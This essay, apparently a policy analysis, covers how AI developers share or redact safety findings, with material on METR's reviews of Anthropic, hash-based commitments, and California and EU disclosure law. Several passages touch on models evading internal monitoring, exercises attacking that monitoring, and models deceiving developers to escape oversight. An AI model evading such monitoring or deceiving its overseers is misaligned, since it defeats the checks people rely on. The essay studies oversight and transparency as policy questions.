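If each developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the pace of the common limit, because none could get ahead by working faster. Each discovery would also advance every developer's models at once, so the developer that made it would bear all of the added danger instead of a fraction.

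Bostrom's warning and Gan's result concern different degrees of openness. Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication, which removes the advantage of being first. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with delays, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign competitors can read what they publish. A little more openness about capabilities might therefore narrow the leader's margin without removing the advantage of being first, which is the situation Bostrom feared. Gan also holds safety effort constant, so the model doesn't cover the risk of helping an especially careless competitor.

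Theorists disagree about whether competitors should know how advanced each other's models are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that this knowledge increased the danger, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to skimp on safety. They modeled a single race in which no team can react to the others' choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The threat that both will race later can persuade both to slow down now. That threat works best if each company can see what the other is doing, and Gan notes that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found slowing down harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

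The case for sharing safety methods is less disputed, but Gan's figures suggest that safety work only partly reduces the risk. Raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, much less than slowing down did. Shared methods might let developers learn more without using more resources, but by themselves they wouldn't remove the reward for racing. Gan says the White House Accord wouldn't either, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

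### The Frontier Model Forum and the Paris Call

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, tries to get competing developers to exchange information routinely. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes an agreement that the Forum drafted and that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in March 2025. The four companies committed to sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. The capabilities of concern include acting autonomously.

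Companies have good reason to exchange warnings about attacks. Someone who finds a way around one company's filter will probably try it on the others, and a warning reveals little about how the company trains its models. Companies give up more by sharing capability advances, because competitors learn what is achievable. But the public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safe, which the self-driving companies were reluctant to share. It is also unclear how binding the agreement is.

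Private exchanges like these make it harder for outsiders to tell whether two companies made a discovery independently. There is no public evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI used the agreement for their encryption findings.

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

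An incident alert can prevent a second accident without revealing a valuable method. But the company that sends it admits a failure, perhaps to customers and regulators as well as competitors. Without a deadline, the company can wait until the news is already public. Alerts would be more useful if companies agreed on what counts as serious and sent them within a fixed number of days, with enough detail for recipients to check their own models. Google's absence also matters, because it would otherwise have been bound by both agreements.

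### Antitrust limits on cooperation

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and regulators may suspect that companies exchanging information about safety are also discussing prices or release dates. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that the division wanted a strong American AI industry but didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

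Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, had sounded more relaxed in March. He said antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening because at least five leading developers were competing vigorously, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). This offers only limited reassurance to companies that want to cooperate, since officials who value that competition might object to an agreement that weakens it.

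The antitrust risk depends on what companies share or agree to do. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a policy statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warning other companies about a new way around a model's filters closely resembles such an exchange. Agreeing to delay new models is much riskier, even if the purpose is safety, because it limits what customers can buy. If the law imposed the limit, companies would largely avoid this problem because they would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

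Companies unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A company that cites antitrust law as its reason for not sharing safety methods, but has never asked for such a letter, probably has other reasons too.

### Remedies for particular motives

An exchange agreement does little to help a researcher who has no time to write a paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* recommends short research notes for early results, which would take less effort to publish. It also suggests tax breaks for companies that lose money by publishing useful safety methods. The tax breaks would directly address the revenue motive for secrecy, but officials would need a way to tell valuable methods from trivial ones.

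Wasil and colleagues propose private repositories that record when a researcher deposited a finding. The researcher could later prove who found it first, which removes one reason to rush to publish. A repository could also help expose hoarding if an auditor could compare its contents with what the company had published or shared. The forum post proposes such audits, with the auditor bound to secrecy.

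A law requiring publication would bind companies that ignore voluntary schemes, but they might respond by no longer writing down findings they would have to publish, or by classifying safety work as product development. A narrower duty to tell other developers about a serious failure and a working remedy would be easier to enforce, because an investigator could start from the failure and ask who knew how to prevent it.

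## Letting outsiders check a claim while the method stays secret

An investigator can ask a company what it knew, but the public still has to decide whether to believe the answer. A company that withholds a method usually gains from being believed, because announcing a dangerous discovery advertises its models' capabilities and declaring a model safe lets the company sell it. The best outside confirmation of the December encryption weaknesses came from Britain's NCSC, which had learned of them from the NSA.

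Outsiders can check some claims without trusting the company that makes them. If a company says it can break a cipher in practice, a stranger can give it a new public key and ask for the matching private key. This doesn't work if the attack costs too much to run, and it can't test whether a model is safe. A zero-knowledge proof covers more cases, but only claims that a program can check. For other claims, the company has to leave a record that people can check later, or let someone read the evidence in confidence.

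### A fingerprint that proves a date

A company can publish a statement's hash, or fingerprint, to commit to the statement without revealing it. The standard hash function SHA-256 turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin with d7a8fbb3. Adding a period to the end of the sentence changes those first eight characters to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash.

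Suppose a company discovers an attack. It writes a memo saying "Our method breaks curve X in 2⁹⁰ steps", adds a long random number, and prints their combined fingerprint in a newspaper. A year later it publishes the memo and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the printed one. To cheat, the company would have needed two different memos with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, roughly as much work as the best public attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve.

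The random number stops people from guessing the memo. Without it, if there were 50 plausible curves and 68 plausible step counts, from 2⁶⁰ to 2¹²⁷, a laptop could hash all 3,400 versions of the sentence in under a second. The newspaper matters because a company could backdate a page on its own website.

The fingerprint proves only that the company had the memo by October. The company may have known of the attack for months before that, or copied it from a rival. The attack also may not work. The researchers who wrongly thought they had found a fast attack on HAWK in June could have published a valid fingerprint of their write-up.

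A company can also publish several fingerprints and later reveal only the statements that make it look good. For example, it could commit to both "our next model is safe" and "our next model is dangerous" on the same day, then reveal whichever turned out to be right. A numbered public list of commitments would help, because readers could count how many the company had not revealed.

Fingerprints of Anthropic's and OpenAI's research notes, published when each company made its discovery, could later show which company had which result by what date, but not whether OpenAI had a hint.

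### METR's October review

Unlike a fingerprint, a confidential reviewer can judge whether a secret claim is true. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. One evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models.

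*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behavior their developer did not intend. The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

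Anthropic's case also relied on monitoring, its systems for tracking what its models do inside the company. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic left out of the public one led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

The hidden examples did not reverse the conclusion about July's models, because that conclusion depended mostly on the models' limited abilities. The examples matter more for later models, since monitoring will have to prevent more of the harm as abilities grow.

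Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they could help a model or an intruder avoid the monitoring. But withholding them also made the company look safer, and readers can't tell which reason was decisive.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and their conclusions did not change during its pre-publication checks. Readers learned that the examples counted against the company without seeing them.

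### METR's November assessment

METR had far more access for its next assessment but could publish much less of what it found most useful. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimates how much faster the company's AI research had become.

METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

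Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

| Subject | What METR saw | What readers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores for unreleased models | An estimated trend, with ranges |
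| Intermediate measures of progress | Key measures | That METR had seen them |
| Improvements in algorithms | Estimates of their size | That METR had seen them |
| Bottlenecks and forecasts | Details | That METR had seen them |
| Staff opinion | Interviews and informal polls | Some remarks and an average |
| Computing power spent on capabilities and on safety | No completed check, because Anthropic dropped it midway | That Anthropic had dropped the check |

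Readers therefore missed much of the strongest evidence but saw some of the weakest, such as an emoji poll of Anthropic's staff described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). On average, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

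The published test results support a vaguer conclusion than METR's. Its main analysis found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the METR team estimated about two, partly because of evidence the public can't see.

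METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace at which Anthropic improved its models doubled, then without AI's help it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Readers can't weigh these explanations properly because they lack some of the evidence METR used to compare them.

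METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a serious limitation of confidential review. One competent reader can confirm that a program recovers a secret key, but experts might disagree about what ambiguous evidence shows about the pace of research. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar point about the risk of losing control of AI. Companies rarely make standardized claims about this risk that someone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure it, so Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop from judgments nobody else can inspect.

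### The public and private versions of one estimate

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

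METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it let readers assume a comfortable margin when the gap on the indicator was 1.5%. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

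A report can also leave out evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarized. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether leaving this material out was appropriate, but it did find that the summary had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

METR (2026) wrote in its original review of that report that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. More reviewers should separate their conclusions this way, so that readers know what the company's published case supports and how much the reviewer is adding.

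Some redactions matter much less. The published version of METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out material such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR could list what was missing, and none of it had affected the conclusions.

### What a reviewer risks

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions, which means a company can influence even an unpaid reviewer by deciding whom to invite back.

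Anthropic could also decline individual requests from METR. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company that can choose its evaluators and decline parts of the evaluation keeps a good deal of control over the result, even if every evaluator is honest.

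Reviewers who test a company's systems themselves can depend less on what the company chooses to write down. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

Each additional reader also gives spies another target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses. Bringing a reviewer to the company's premises would be safer than sending them a method of breaking a widely used cipher.

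### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the full METR report or an explanation of the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) and refused. White gave the same general reason for all the redactions and accepted that they make METR's work hard for others to verify.

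Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material, but doesn't rule out showing it in confidence to a committee that has to judge the risks.

Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the report is weaker when the request is confidential, since members of Parliament don't build competing models. But the company could reasonably worry that the report would leak or that the committee would later decide to publish it. In 2018, another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Having a technical adviser bound to secrecy read the report and brief the committee on its conclusions would reduce that risk.

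### Redactions under California and EU law

A company can't choose who reads a confidential filing with a regulator, as it can with a voluntary review. California and the European Union both have rules for such filings, but California's regulators receive much less information.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish reports on new models, and large developers to publish a safety framework as well. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the full text for five years. The description can be vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret.

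Nobody outside the company automatically receives the full text. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every quarter. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin (2025). Officials can share these incident reports with the governor, legislators and federal agencies. The public can't obtain them under the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out.

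The December encryption weaknesses would probably not count as a critical safety incident. The law's definition covers actual harm, dangerous loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade oversight, but not a mathematical discovery made during testing.

California's attorney general can sue a developer that violates SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins. But the law gives journalists and researchers no procedure for contesting a redaction they doubt. An article in Lawfare criticized draft transparency bills for the same gap, warning that developers could redact so much that the public version would be incomprehensible. Andrea Martinez says it is also unclear which justifications suffice when a document contains another company's secrets.

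SB 53's redaction rules apply to documents that developers publish to comply with the law. METR published the November assessment itself, so the law probably didn't require anyone to disclose the redactions. Readers learned about them because METR had negotiated the right to mention them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, sets out how to meet them. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks and a report on each model, which they can redact only where national security law requires it. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can leave out of the summaries anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial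 information.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk |
| Who receives the full documents | Nobody automatically | The AI Office |
| Who can challenge what a company withholds | The attorney general, in court | The Commission, which can demand information, test a model and impose fines |

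The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks. The Commission must protect trade secrets in the information it receives. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a document and appeal if it refuses. It can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The European system gives an independent official a better chance of noticing a misleading summary. But the public benefits only if the AI Office's staff understand the evidence and the office is willing to disclose at least whether that evidence supports the summary, as METR did in October.

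### When a redaction is justified

These cases suggest judging a redaction by whether the company gives a specific reason for it, whether someone independent has read the removed text, and whether there is a date for reconsidering it.

A developer's reason for removing a passage should name a harm that publishing that passage could cause. Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers plausibly applies to detailed estimates of its improvements in algorithms. But keeping such information secret also protects a commercial advantage, so a company could cite this concern to hide almost anything about its research. A separate reason for each kind of evidence withheld would be easier to judge than one reason for all of it.

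An independent reader should judge a company's redactions as well as its conclusions. In November, METR reported Anthropic's reason for its redactions but did not endorse it. A reader could instead say whether the reason given for each redaction fits, and give one estimate based on the public evidence and another based on all the evidence, including what was redacted. Where the evidence is ambiguous, a regulator should choose a second reader, whom the company can't punish by withdrawing access.

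White called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, but gave no date for a decision. If competitors are only months behind, many of the redacted estimates may be of little use to them within a year or two. Anthropic could promise that after 12 months it will either release the text or give the reader a new reason for withholding it. The release date for an attack on a cipher should depend on how many systems still use the cipher, with a fixed deadline for checking that number.

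A company could also publish a fingerprint of the full text alongside the redacted version, so readers could later confirm that the full text hadn't been altered. It would need to add a random number to the text before fingerprinting it here too, or someone could uncover a single redacted figure by trying every plausible value.
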